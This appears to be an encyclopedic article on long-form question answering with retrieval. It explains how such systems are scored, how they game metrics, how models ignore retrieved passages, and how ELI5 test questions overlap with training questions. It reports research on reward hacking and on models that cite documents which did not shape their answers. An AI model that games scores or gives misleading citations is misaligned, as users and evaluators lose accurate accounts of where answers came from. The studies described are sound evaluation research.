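# Copying and evaluation gaming in long-form question answering with retrieval

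## How long-form question answering with retrieval works and how it is scored

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more of text. Questions such as why most boats are white, or how shampoo works, need an explanation rather than a name or a date. Most LFQA systems first search a collection of documents and then write an answer using the results. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and search engines and chat assistants now answer many questions this way. As a research task, LFQA dates from *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite et al., 2019), which introduced the first large dataset for it.

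A short answer is easy to grade because it either matches the correct answer or doesn't. A long answer can be good in many ways, so researchers use automatic scores as a substitute for a careful reader's judgement. Since 2021, several studies have shown that a system can score well while relying little, or not at all, on the documents it retrieved. How this happens depends on what each part of the system does and what each score measures.

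### One question through a system

Fan and colleagues' dataset includes the question "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" A retrieval-based system answers it using two components, a retriever that searches and a generator that writes. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) describe both in detail for their own system, which led the public ranking in April 2021.

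The retriever uses an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector of 128 numbers. The encoder turns each paragraph-length piece of Wikipedia into a vector in advance. When it receives the jellyfish question, it does the same, and the retriever returns the seven pieces whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's vector. These seven pieces are the retrieved passages.

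This only works if questions end up near texts that help to answer them, and the original dataset does not record which Wikipedia paragraphs those are. Krishna and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on the human answers instead. Write $s_{ij}$ for the inner product of the vector of question $i$ with the vector of answer $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ measures how well a question fits its own answer. Over a batch of $b=12{,}288$ question–answer pairs, training minimises

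$$-\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{b}e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The fraction approaches 1 when a question's vector fits its own answer much better than it fits the other answers in the batch. The hope is that an encoder that puts the jellyfish question near a Reddit answer about jellyfish will also put it near the Wikipedia paragraph about jellyfish.

The generator is a language model with 486 million parameters. Krishna and colleagues first trained it on about 28,000 books published before 1919, so that it would produce long, coherent text, and then on the question-answering data. Each training example joins the retrieved passages, the question and the human answer in that order, and the model learns to predict the answer piece by piece. Nothing in this objective directly rewards using the passages. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer, the model can ignore the passages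 without predicting any worse.

Newer systems divide the work in the same way, but the generator is now usually a general-purpose language model that receives the passages in its prompt. For example, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses four such models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### The datasets

ELI5 takes its name from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It contains 272,000 questions, each paired with its highest-voted reply, which averages about 130 words. Because the replies were written for Reddit, the dataset originally had no source documents. Fan and colleagues added them later by taking the 100 most relevant pages for each question from a public web archive and condensing them into passages totaling about 860 words. In a sample of 500 questions, they judged that 65% of these texts contained the full answer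 and 92% contained something relevant. A system using only the supplied text therefore could not have fully answered about a third of the questions.

Many later results use a second version of ELI5. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, included it in a benchmark of eleven datasets that all draw on one snapshot of Wikipedia. To grade the search, they needed to know which pages answered each question, so they showed crowd workers four passages per question, found by existing search systems, and asked whether any of them sufficed. A passage counted if at least two of three workers accepted it. This left 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions with at least one page containing an accepted passage. The workers agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the labels for the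 "right page" for an ELI5 question are rather unreliable.

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) is more tightly controlled, with 6,316 questions that look simple but are ambiguous. "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two right answers, because a revolution changed the ruler that year. Trained annotators received the possible readings of each question, with a short answer to each, and wrote a combined answer of about 65 words that covers all the readings and explains how they relate.

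*CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 2,555 real Google searches with one Wikipedia passage that contains the whole answer. It also includes 2,391 searches whose passage contains no answer, to test whether a system declines to answer. For the answerable questions, annotators marked the relevant sentences in the passage and combined them into a short reply, and they were allowed to copy and paste.

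*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the questions least like trivia. It collected 2,177 questions across 32 fields from people with training and at least three years of work in their field, who submitted questions they had met on the job or were curious about. Six systems answered them, five built on GPT-4 plus Microsoft's Bing Chat. The experts then checked the answers to their own questions sentence by sentence, judging whether the cited evidence supported each sentence and correcting what was wrong.

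### Four kinds of score

The oldest kind compares the answer with a reference answer, which is one that a human wrote ("gold" in many papers). The usual measure is ROUGE-L, from a package for grading summaries that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. It rests on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, then

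$$P=\frac{\ell}{m},\qquad R=\frac{\ell}{n},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $F$, which combines them, is the score that papers mostly report. Suppose the reference is "jellyfish have no brain but they have a simple nerve net" (11 words) and the answer is "jellyfish have a simple nerve net and no brain" (9 words). The longest shared sequence is "jellyfish have a simple nerve net", so $\ell=6$, $P=6/9$, $R=6/11$ and $F=0.6$. Both sentences state the same facts, and the answer loses points for their order.

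Papers usually multiply the ROUGE-L score by 100, and when a question has several references they take the best match. Stelmakh and colleagues report that two annotators' answers to the same ASQA question score 49.6 against each other on average, and two Reddit answers to the same ELI5 question score 16.9. Precision and recall can differ widely. When Rosenthal and colleagues compared their annotators' answers with the full passages the answers were based on, precision was 94 and recall was 32, so nearly every word of an answer occurs in the passage in the same order, and the answer covers about a third of the passage. Krishna and colleagues found that ROUGE-L is an unreliable guide to the quality of ELI5 answers.

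Retrieval scores grade the search alone. If the annotators marked $R$ pages as the complete evidence for a question, R-precision is $r/R$, where $r$ is the number of those pages among the top $R$ results. For most ELI5 questions $R$ is 1, and the score is simply 1 if the first page is the right one and 0 if it isn't. KILT combines this with word overlap. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{KILT-RL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ROUGE-L}_i\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{R-precision}_i=1],$$

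so an answer keeps its ROUGE-L when the right page came out on top and otherwise gets zero, however good it is. The best variant of Krishna and colleagues' system had a ROUGE-L of 23.2 and an R-precision of 10.7%, and its combined score was 2.4. That was enough for first place.

Faithfulness scores need no reference answer. A checker, itself a language model and often a small one, reads the passages $P$ and one sentence $y_s$ of the answer and returns $g(y_s,P)$, its estimate of the probability that the passages support the sentence. In the form that Pham and colleagues give, an answer $y$ of $n$ sentences scores

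$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(y_s,P)\ge\kappa],$$

the share of its sentences that clear a threshold $\kappa$. Not every tool with a "faithfulness" setting computes this. DeepEval, an evaluation toolkit, looks for claims that contradict the passages and lets everything else through. When the experimenters in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ran their system with no passages at all, DeepEval returned 0.978, higher than the 0.893 to 0.902 it gave when there were passages to contradict.

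Nugget scores start from a list of nuggets, each a fact or a question with its answer, that a good answer should contain. A language model judges whether the answer contains each nugget, and the score is the share it finds. The earlier ASQA dataset uses a similar method without a judge. One of its questions asks who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, and the expected items are Rick Kriseman for 2017 and 2013 and Bill Foster for 2009. The simpler of its two measures checks whether the expected names occur in the long answer. The other, Disambig-F1, has a question-answering model answer each specific question ("who won in 2009?") from the long answer alone and compares the results with the expected ones. Both measure recall, so adding a false statement to an otherwise complete answer barely lowers the score.

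### Support and dependence

Papers on LFQA call an answer "grounded" in two senses, and an answer can be grounded in one sense but not the other. It is supported if its content follows from the passages, and it is dependent on the evidence if different passages would have led to a different answer.

Suppose two models are asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given a passage which explains that Berlin is the capital and that Bonn used to be the seat of government. The first model learned the fact in training and writes "Berlin", as it would have with an unrelated passage. The passage supports this answer, but the answer does not depend on it. The second model would have written "Berlin" without a passage, but it misreads this one and writes "Bonn". Its answer depends on the passage even though the passage does not support it.

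The Berlin question comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call the first situation post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it, which is a stricter use of "faithful" than the one in faithfulness scores. The causal effect is hard to check because an answer from memory can be identical, word for word, to one taken from the document. In ExpertQA, two of the six systems write the answer first and search for evidence afterwards, so an expert may well find a sentence fully supported by a page that cannot have influenced it.

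In practice, too, an answer can depend on the retrieved passages without being supported by them. For the St. Petersburg question, Stelmakh and colleagues gave their model passages reporting that Kriseman beat Rick Baker in 2017 with 51.62% of the vote. The answer repeats the 51.62%, which almost certainly came from the passages, but it names Baker as the 2017 winner and Kriseman as the winner of a 2016 election that never took place.

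A checker can test whether a passage supports an answer by comparing the two texts, but testing whether the answer depends on the passage requires changing the passages and running the system again. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones, their leading system wrote answers that were about as good as before. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) replace the name that answers the question with another of the same type, so that the passage conflicts with the model's memory and the answer shows which one the model used. *CUE-R* (2026) describes a finer-grained procedure that replaces or duplicates single passages and records what changes.

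KILT's combined score involves no such intervention. It requires a good page and a good answer to the same question, but doesn't check whether the answer draws on the page. Petroni and colleagues concede that the supporting page "can come from anywhere, including a different system". *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering* (Roy, 2021) makes the same criticism. A generator paired with a search engine could place well without ever seeing the search results.

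### Gaming, and where systems copy from

Gaming a score means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to. Sometimes it is deliberate, as when Krishna and colleagues entered two intentionally useless systems in the KILT ranking, under the name "Metrics Test", to see how high they would rank. More often the cause is training. An optimiser that adjusts a model to raise a number keeps whatever adjustments raise it, including any that don't improve the answers, which researchers call reward hacking. A dataset can produce the same effect when its test questions resemble its training questions.

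Much of the gaming in LFQA consists of copying from training answers, the question or the retrieved passages. When a new question resembles one from training, the old answer is often good enough, whether the system looks it up or the model has stored it in its weights. Fan and colleagues already tested a simple version of this, a baseline that returns the answer to the most similar training question.

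A system can copy words from the question that are likely to appear in the reference answer. An answer to the jellyfish question, for example, will very likely contain "jellyfish", "brains" and "nervous". One of ASQA's baselines repeats the question eight times to reach the length of a normal answer.

A system can also copy by lifting whole sentences from the retrieved passages. Another of Fan and colleagues' baselines selects five sentences from the web text and returns them in their original order. Its answer on jellyfish opens with "But none of these hypotheses make much sense for a jellyfish", although the answer doesn't include the hypotheses. Repeating a training answer or the question requires no search, whereas an answer lifted from the passages depends on them completely and is almost always supported by them. But it gives very little evidence of whether the model can answer correctly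 in its own words.

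## Whether an answer depends on the retrieved evidence

Krishna and colleagues built a system that took first place in the KILT ranking for ELI5. Its retriever chose seven Wikipedia passages for each question and passed them to a generator, which wrote the answer. The researchers found almost no evidence that the passages contributed to the system's high scores.

### The random-passage control

The generator is a Routing Transformer, a language model for long inputs. An ordinary Transformer compares every piece of the text with every other piece, which takes much more computation as the text grows. In a Routing Transformer, the lower layers compare each piece only with its neighbours, while the upper layers group pieces from anywhere in the text and compare them within each group. This lets seven passages, a question and an answer fit into one input. Krishna and colleagues put the highest-ranked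 passage last, close to the answer, where the lower layers could reach it most easily.

The control used the same trained system but gave its generator random paragraphs from Wikipedia instead of the seven retrieved passages. If the answers depended on the retrieved passages, they should have become worse and shared fewer words with those passages.

The generator picks each next word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to $p$. The table gives the results for the system's more cautious setting, $p = 0.6$.

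| | Answers written from retrieved passages | Answers written from random passages | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 24.42 | 24.20 | – |
| Words that also occur in the retrieved passages | 52.3% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Word pairs that also occur in the retrieved passages | 9.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Nouns, names and numbers that occur in the retrieved passages but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% | 28.8% |

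The answers in the middle column share about half of their words with passages that the generator never received. Much of this overlap is common words such as "the" and "is", since the overlap with random passages is about 39%. But even for nouns, names and numbers that don't come from the question, the difference is less than three percentage points. Among the answers written from retrieved passages, those that shared more words with the passages did not score noticeably better (the correlation was 0.09).

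A poor retriever could explain why replacing its passages with random ones made little difference. It ranked the right page first for only about one test question in ten. Krishna and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 23% of validation questions for which at least one of the seven retrieved passages came from a page the annotators had chosen. ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved passages and 23.91 with random ones. This only partly rules out the retriever as the explanation, because a passage can come from the right page but be the wrong paragraph, and KILT's labels for the right page are unreliable.

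Volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, also judged which of two answers was better, without being told which passages each was based on. At $p=0.6$, they chose the answer from retrieved passages 40% of the time and the answer from random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. At $p=0.9$, which lets the generator sample from a wider range of words, they chose the answer from retrieved passages 31% of the time and the one from random passages 37% of the time.

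In one example, about shielding electronics, the answer written from retrieved passages is vague and warns about "shielding them from your remote control". The answer written from random paragraphs recommends building a Faraday cage, as the human answer does. That recommendation must have come from the generator's weights. The generator most likely picked it up from another Reddit answer, since it was trained first on books published before 1919 and then on ELI5.

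### How strong the evidence is

There were too few votes to rule out an advantage of several percentage points for retrieved passages. The first comparison had 193 votes and the second had 169. If the votes are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of retrieved passages runs from about −5 to +19 percentage points in the first setting and from about −19 to +6 in the second. Pooling the two gives 130 votes for retrieved passages and 127 for random ones, with an interval from about −8 to +10. A large advantage would probably have been detected, because volunteers using the same method preferred human answers to the system's by 68% to 14%.

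The votes provide very little evidence about factual correctness, where one would most expect retrieval to help. At $p=0.6$, answers from retrieved passages received ten votes on correctness and answers from random ones received two, with nine ties. At $p=0.9$, the counts were 23 and 29, with 30 ties. Krishna and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the smaller sample. Their volunteers also said they often didn't know the subject well enough to judge whether an answer was correct.

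The near-tie in ROUGE-L is also weaker evidence than it looks. Repeating the question earns a competitive ROUGE-L score on ELI5, so the measure could miss a real improvement in content. The overlap figures are more informative because they directly measure what the answers share with the passages, and they do show a faint trace of the passages in the nouns and numbers.

Retrieval also slightly lowered the generator's perplexity on the human answers, from 18.1 to 17.8. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so the passages helped the generator a little in predicting what a human had written, although they did not noticeably improve the answers it wrote itself.

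The control tests whether the quality of the answers depends on the passages, not whether their content does. The two answers about shielding electronics differ, but the generator picks words at random, so it would probably have produced two different answers from the same passages as well. To separate the effect of the passages from that of the random word choice, one would have to compare how much answers differ when the passages change with how much they differ when the passages stay the same. The defensible conclusion is that the retrieved passages made little or no difference to the quality of this system's answers and had very little effect on their content.

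Krishna and colleagues suspected that other systems had the same problem. BART, a general language model that answered without any passages, had a ROUGE-L of 20.6 on the test set. BART combined with a retriever called DPR scored 17.4, and RAG, a system that also pairs BART with a retriever and shares its name with the general technique, scored 14.1. Retrieval clearly didn't help these systems by this measure, but they didn't necessarily ignore the passages. The passages may well have lowered the scores, perhaps by distracting the generator or making its answers shorter. The control could have settled this, but Krishna and colleagues had only the systems' published scores, not their answers.

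### How unconnected components can earn KILT's combined score

The KILT ranking was meant to reward systems that both retrieve and answer well. Its combined score counts an answer's ROUGE-L only if the system ranked the right page first. This is a reasonable check for short answers, because the right page often contains the exact answer, and a system that returns both probably found the answer on that page. But a long answer can be good without containing anything from the page.

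The published scores make it possible to see how loosely the two parts were connected. If a share $r$ of the questions has the right page in first place, the combined score is

$$\text{KILT-RL}=r\cdot\overline{\text{ROUGE-L}}_{\text{right page}},$$

where the last factor is the average ROUGE-L on those questions alone. Dividing the combined score by $r$ therefore shows how well a system answered when its retrieval succeeded. For the leading system this is $2.4/0.107\approx 22.4$, compared with 23.2 over all questions. For BART with DPR it is about 17.8, compared with 17.4. These two systems wrote about equally good answers, as ROUGE-L measures them, whether or not they had the right page. RAG did slightly better with the right page, at about 15.5 compared with 14.1, though that rests on fewer than 70 questions.

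We can use the same scores to roughly estimate how much credit a system could earn if its generator never read the search results, which is the flaw that Krishna and colleagues criticise. BART's entry had a combined score of 0 because it retrieved nothing. If the leading system's search results had been attached to BART's answers after they were written, the expected score would have been about $0.107\times 20.6\approx 2.2$, assuming that BART does equally well on the questions where the search found the right page. That is higher than the score of either RAG or BART with DPR, even though BART's answers would be unchanged.

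The score also unfairly penalizes models that answer well from memory. Since only the first-ranked page counts for most questions, a system that combines several passages can lose all credit if it ranks the marked page second.

### Why a generator learns to ignore its passages

Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is source-reference divergence, a term from research on generating text from tables. It means that the text a model learns to imitate contains a lot that isn't in its source. Redditors wrote the ELI5 answers without seeing the retrieved passages. About 8% of the nouns, names and numbers in their answers occur in the question, and another 29% occur in the passages. To predict the remaining 63% or so, the generator must draw on something else. A generator trained on such pairs therefore learns to rely little on the passages.

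Krishna and colleagues also tried training the retriever jointly with the generator, and the result fits this explanation. Perplexity improved only when they used the human answer as the search query. A real system wouldn't have that answer to search with, but the result suggests that the generator could benefit from passages if they were close enough to the text it had to predict.

The second explanation is that the generator had already seen most of the questions in training. At least 81% of the validation questions have a paraphrase in the training set, so a model that remembers the training answers has little need for Wikipedia. The two explanations can both be true, and they would reinforce each other, because a model gains more from memorising answers when the retrieved passages are poor. Neither was tested directly. To test the second, one could run the random-passage control only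 on questions without a paraphrase in the training set and see whether retrieval matters there.

Both explanations concern a model trained on ELI5, so they predict that a model trained in another way might behave differently.

### Later language models

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether answers depend on the retrieved passages in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, using 271 ELI5 questions. They used general-purpose language models, mainly GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a much smaller open model with 7 billion parameters. They did not train the models on the dataset, but put the passages in the prompt with an instruction to use them. Each model answered every question without passages and with each of four different sets of passages.

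One set of passages came from WebGPT, an OpenAI system trained to search the web before answering, another from people who had searched for themselves, and a third from a plain Bing search. For the random set, Chen and colleagues used WebGPT passages retrieved for a different question. They judged that the WebGPT passages contained enough information to answer 85% of a sample of 20 questions, compared with 50% for the human set and 45% for Bing.

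Annotators checked each sentence of the answers to 100 of the questions against the WebGPT passages. The passages supported 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences when it had received them, and 22% when it had answered without any passages. For Alpaca, the figures were 61% and 23%.

The 22% and 23% measure how often sentences are supported by passages that cannot have influenced them, simply because the model and the web contain the same information. Treating the 85% as the share of the answer that came from the passages is therefore an overestimate, since GPT-3.5 might have written some of those sentences anyway. The size of the overestimate is hard to determine.

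For the remaining combinations, Chen and colleagues used an automatic checker. By its measure, the WebGPT passages supported 73.5% of GPT-3.5's sentences when the model had received them, 34.0% when it had received nothing and 33.5% when it had received random passages. Replacing the WebGPT passages with random ones therefore more than halved the support, to about the level of answers written without any passages. The effect was smaller with the Bing passages, which supported 48.5% of the sentences when GPT-3.5 had received them and 24.8% when it had not. The checker's figures differ from the annotators' by 12 points, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but the gap between having the passages and not having them is large by either measure.

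The answers also tended to present information in the same order as the passages, even though the passages were separate documents joined end to end. This tendency weakened but did not disappear when Chen and colleagues shuffled the documents. It is rather convincing evidence that the answers depended on the passages, since nothing would lead a model answering from memory to follow that order.

GPT-4 reacted differently to the random passages, often declining to answer. Its answers averaged 480 words without passages, 325 with the WebGPT passages and only 37 with random ones. A random-passage control would show a large effect here, but it would be misleading, because a model could check whether the passages are on topic, refuse if they are not, and otherwise answer entirely from memory. The passages would then affect only its decision to answer. Ruling this out requires examining the content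 of the answers, as the comparison of supported sentences does for GPT-3.5, or changing details within relevant passages, as Ju and colleagues do when they replace a name.

Chen and colleagues think their result differs from the 2021 one because the earlier model rarely saw relevant passages in training and could memorise answers to overlapping questions. Krishna and colleagues had suggested the same two causes. Chen and colleagues' data give some support to the first. Annotators found 95% of WebGPT's sentences supported by its passages, a higher share than for GPT-3.5 or Alpaca with the same passages. WebGPT had learned to answer ELI5 questions while reading documents, so training on ELI5 questions does not in itself teach a model to ignore its passages. However, WebGPT has 175 billion parameters and was reading passages it had chosen itself, so its training may not be the only reason for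 the high share.

The studies also differ in that Krishna and colleagues measured whether the answers got better, while Chen and colleagues measured whether their content changed. GPT-3.5's answers clearly took up material from the passages, but nobody in the 2023 study judged whether this made them more correct or helpful. Taking up material can even introduce errors. One question was how seismologists tell natural earthquakes from those that humans cause. According to the retrieved text, explosions produce larger P waves (the fast pressure waves that arrive first) than earthquakes do. But the answer, most of which comes word for word from the passages, attributes the larger P waves to natural earthquakes.

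### Citations for what the model would have said anyway

Many systems now cite their passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested whether a correct citation is evidence that the answer came from the cited page. Their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, is the published version of the one with the Berlin example.

They define a citation as faithful only if the document influenced the claim as well as supporting it, and they derive two tests from this definition. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or take it from somewhere else. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They ran only the second test, because they considered the first impossible without a better understanding of how the model works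 internally.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it the top five passages for each of 1,444 questions that people had typed into Google. Asked "who played apollo creed in the movie rocky", the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of the passages. They then appended the words "Carl Weathers" to an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added the article to the passages and asked again. The model gave the same answer and also cited the Nixon article.

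They did this with three kinds of document and counted only the cases in which the model repeated its original statement. The model cited the planted document in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the document was unrelated, like the one on Nixon. It cited the planted document in 273 of 476 cases (57%) when it had considered the document relevant but had not cited it before, and in 290 of 525 cases (55%) when it had cited the document for some other statement.

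The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, for the kind of planted document it cited most often. Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which sounds as if more than half of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The experiment did not measure that. They word the figure more accurately in their conclusion, as a share of the insertions.

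The 57% figure also has a weakness that the 12% figure mostly lacks. If a passage is already about Apollo Creed, adding "Carl Weathers" to it might turn it into reasonable support for the answer. Wallat and colleagues checked this by giving the model only the planted document. The model produced the original statement for 57 of the 273 documents that had been relevant but uncited, compared with 111 times when given the documents it had first cited. Most of the planted documents don't seem to have been enough to produce the answer on their own. But 111 is surprisingly low because the model's wording varies from one run to the next, which makes the comparison rather noisy.

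Wallat and colleagues interpret a citation of a planted document as post-rationalization, with the answer itself coming from memory. But the model could have read the answer in the two passages on *Rocky* and then cited every document in which the name occurs. In that case the answer would depend on retrieval, and only the extra citation would be wrong. The experiment shows that this model sometimes attaches citations by matching words, so its citations are a poor guide to where an answer came from. It doesn't measure how often the answer came from memory, and it covers a single model, whose answers averaged 2.4 sentences.

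### Search agents with the evidence removed

Newer systems are often search agents, language models that search many times before they answer, using the results of each search to write the next query. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, examines how much these agents rely on what they find. Its questions have one short answer, such as a name or a year, but its tests are closely related to the random-passage control.

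The first test is closed-book, so the model must answer without any tools. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four closed-book attempts. With search it reached 73%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without search and 69.8% with it. So a good part of a BrowseComp score may reflect what the model already knew. However, a model that can answer a question from memory may still have relied on the search results when it had them.

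For the second test, the researchers used a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of labeled documents. They deleted all the documents that supported the right answers and left those that were irrelevant or only superficially related. Averaged over six models, the success rate was 26.1% without search and 6.2% when the agents searched the remaining documents. The rate fell from 44.5% to 8.0% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 25.5% to 2.3% for Kimi-K2.6.

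The researchers call the underlying problem intrinsic knowledge dependence, meaning that agents guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it. As support, they traced where the key information in each query first appeared, and in more than half of the queries it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from earlier results. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model. This may understate how much of the evidence the agents used, since they could return to a document later, or find the same evidence twice and need it only once.

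But the drop from 26.1% to 6.2% also shows that the agents depended heavily on search. If they had ignored their results, as the 2021 system nearly did, they would have kept giving the answers they knew after the evidence was removed. Even if an agent searches only to confirm a guess, its final answer still depends on whether it finds confirmation.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. The researchers argue that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search turns up nothing, and The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* also describes the search as pulling agents away from correct answers. But the instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt tells the model to "make your best educated guess" when it is uncertain, while the standard prompt for the search agents tells them to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation".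 An agent that follows the second prompt and finds no evidence has a good reason to withhold its guess, but the scoring counts a missing answer as a failure, the same as a wrong one. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the Kimi models ran with a different search prompt and fell just as sharply. The remaining documents may also have led some agents to wrong answers. Separating these explanations would require giving the same instructions in both tests and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

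The researchers' own benchmark avoids much of this difficulty by using questions that the models can't answer from their training data. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact, such as a newly disclosed software vulnerability, published within the 90 days before they built the benchmark. Without tools, every model they tested scored below 2%. With search, scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, so nearly all the correct answers must have depended on something the agents found.

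The same models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. In the published results, the drop on the new questions ranges from about 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to about 36 for Seed 2.0, though the abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives it as 25 to 40 points. People searching the web solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, which suggests that the new ones are not simply harder to research.

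Questions about recent events would also be a good test for long answers, but a less conclusive one than for short answers. If a model correctly gives a year that it couldn't have learned in training, it must have found the year in the retrieved passages. A paragraph about a recent event, however, can take one new fact from the passages and fill the rest with background that the model learned in training, so one would have to test each sentence separately for dependence on the passages.

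## Overlap between training and test questions

People on Reddit often ask questions that others have already asked in different words. If one version of a question ends up in a dataset's training set and another in its test set, a system can answer the second by reproducing the stored answer to the first. A good stored answer is as useful to the person asking as a new one, but reproducing it makes the test overestimate how well the system handles questions it hasn't seen.

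### How much of ELI5 overlaps

Krishna and colleagues used their own retriever to look for training questions that paraphrased validation questions. Its encoder was trained to place each question near its answer, so questions with similar answers should also be close together. For each of 300 validation questions, they took the seven nearest training questions, which gave 2,100 pairs. Three crowd workers rated each pair as unrelated, as different questions on similar topics, or as approximately the same question. The researchers took the majority rating and checked the ratings by hand.

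Most validation questions (81%) had at least one paraphrase among the seven training questions paired with them, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic. Of all the pairs, 39.5% were paraphrases, 47.8% shared only a topic and 12.7% were neither.

The raters didn't agree very well, with a Fleiss' kappa (which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters) of 0.29. Rating errors matter more than usual here because one wrong rating among seven is enough to make a question count as overlapping. If the raters wrongly accepted 5% of pairs, about 30% of the questions without any paraphrase would appear to have one. However, they rated 39.5% of all pairs as paraphrases, or about 3.4 for each overlapping question, so most of the 81% of questions counted as overlapping probably don't depend on a single doubtful pair. The search also missed any paraphrase outside the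 seven nearest questions, which is a reason to read the figure as "at least 81%".

A classifier trained to recognise paraphrased Quora questions gave a much lower figure than human raters did. It found a paraphrase for 43.6% of the whole validation set, and for 46% of the 300 questions that people had rated. Krishna and colleagues found that it often rejected valid paraphrases with very different wording or sentence structure. The human figure is probably closer to the truth, although "approximately the same question" is a fairly generous standard.

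### Why the original filter missed the paraphrases

Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this when they built the dataset. They compared every pair of questions by TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap, and drew the validation and test questions only from those without a close neighbour. In its usual form, TF-IDF gives each word $t$ in a question $q$ the weight

$$w(t,q)=\text{tf}(t,q)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)},$$

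where $\text{tf}(t,q)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the question, $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of questions that contain it and $N$ is the number of all questions. Rare words therefore count for more than common ones. Two questions are close if they give high weights to the same words.

The filter measures similarity only by shared words. "Why do onions make you cry?" and "What in a chopped onion brings tears to your eyes?" have no word in common unless the software reduces plurals to singulars, so their similarity is zero. "Why do onions make you cry?" and "Why do onions make you gassy?" share five of their six words but need different answers. No threshold would remove the first pair and keep the second. The filter therefore removes the paraphrases that are easiest to find and leaves the reworded ones, which a neural network can still match. The threshold may also have been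 too loose. Krishna and colleagues tried an earlier ELI5 demonstration system that displays the closest training question, and for many validation questions the two were nearly identical.

Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a different encoder in a small preprint, *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*. They confirmed that the overlap is substantial but thought it smaller than 81%. They published the distribution of similarity scores but not the share of questions with a paraphrase, so it is hard to say how much smaller. They also examined a preliminary new version of ELI5, from which the dataset's makers had removed most paraphrases above a certain similarity, and found much less overlap. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it uses one automatic similarity score to check another. Only human raters could show whether the reworded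 paraphrases are gone too.

### What copying a training answer would earn

To see how much the overlap could raise scores, Krishna and colleagues scored answers copied from the training set. One baseline returns the longest answer to any of the seven nearest training questions. Another returns whichever of those answers has the highest ROUGE-L against the reference answers. It has no test score because the test set's reference answers are hidden. The table compares these baselines with real systems.

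| ROUGE-L | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART with DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| BART without retrieval | – | 20.6 |
| Leading system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest answer to the nearest training question | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Longest answer to any of the seven nearest | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| Best-scoring answer to the nearest training question | 22.4 | – |
| Best-scoring answer to any of the seven nearest | 28.5 | – |

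A program that only looks up training answers therefore beats both systems that retrieve from Wikipedia and write with BART, but not BART alone or the leading system. Much of its score doesn't depend on the question, since a training answer chosen at random gets 15.5 on the test set. Finding a similar question and taking its longest answer adds only three points, and some of that gain must come from length, because longer answers tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores.

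The 28.5 is higher than any system's score, but it may be inflated by using the reference to choose the best of many candidates, which would raise the score even if the candidates were irrelevant. There is a hint of this in the table, where going from one neighbouring question to seven adds six points when the answer is chosen by the reference, but almost nothing when it is chosen by length. A fair comparison would use the reference to pick the best of equally many random training answers, and Krishna and colleagues don't report one. They do show that the training set usually contains an answer that would score very well, if a system could find it.

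### Whether the leading system answered from storage

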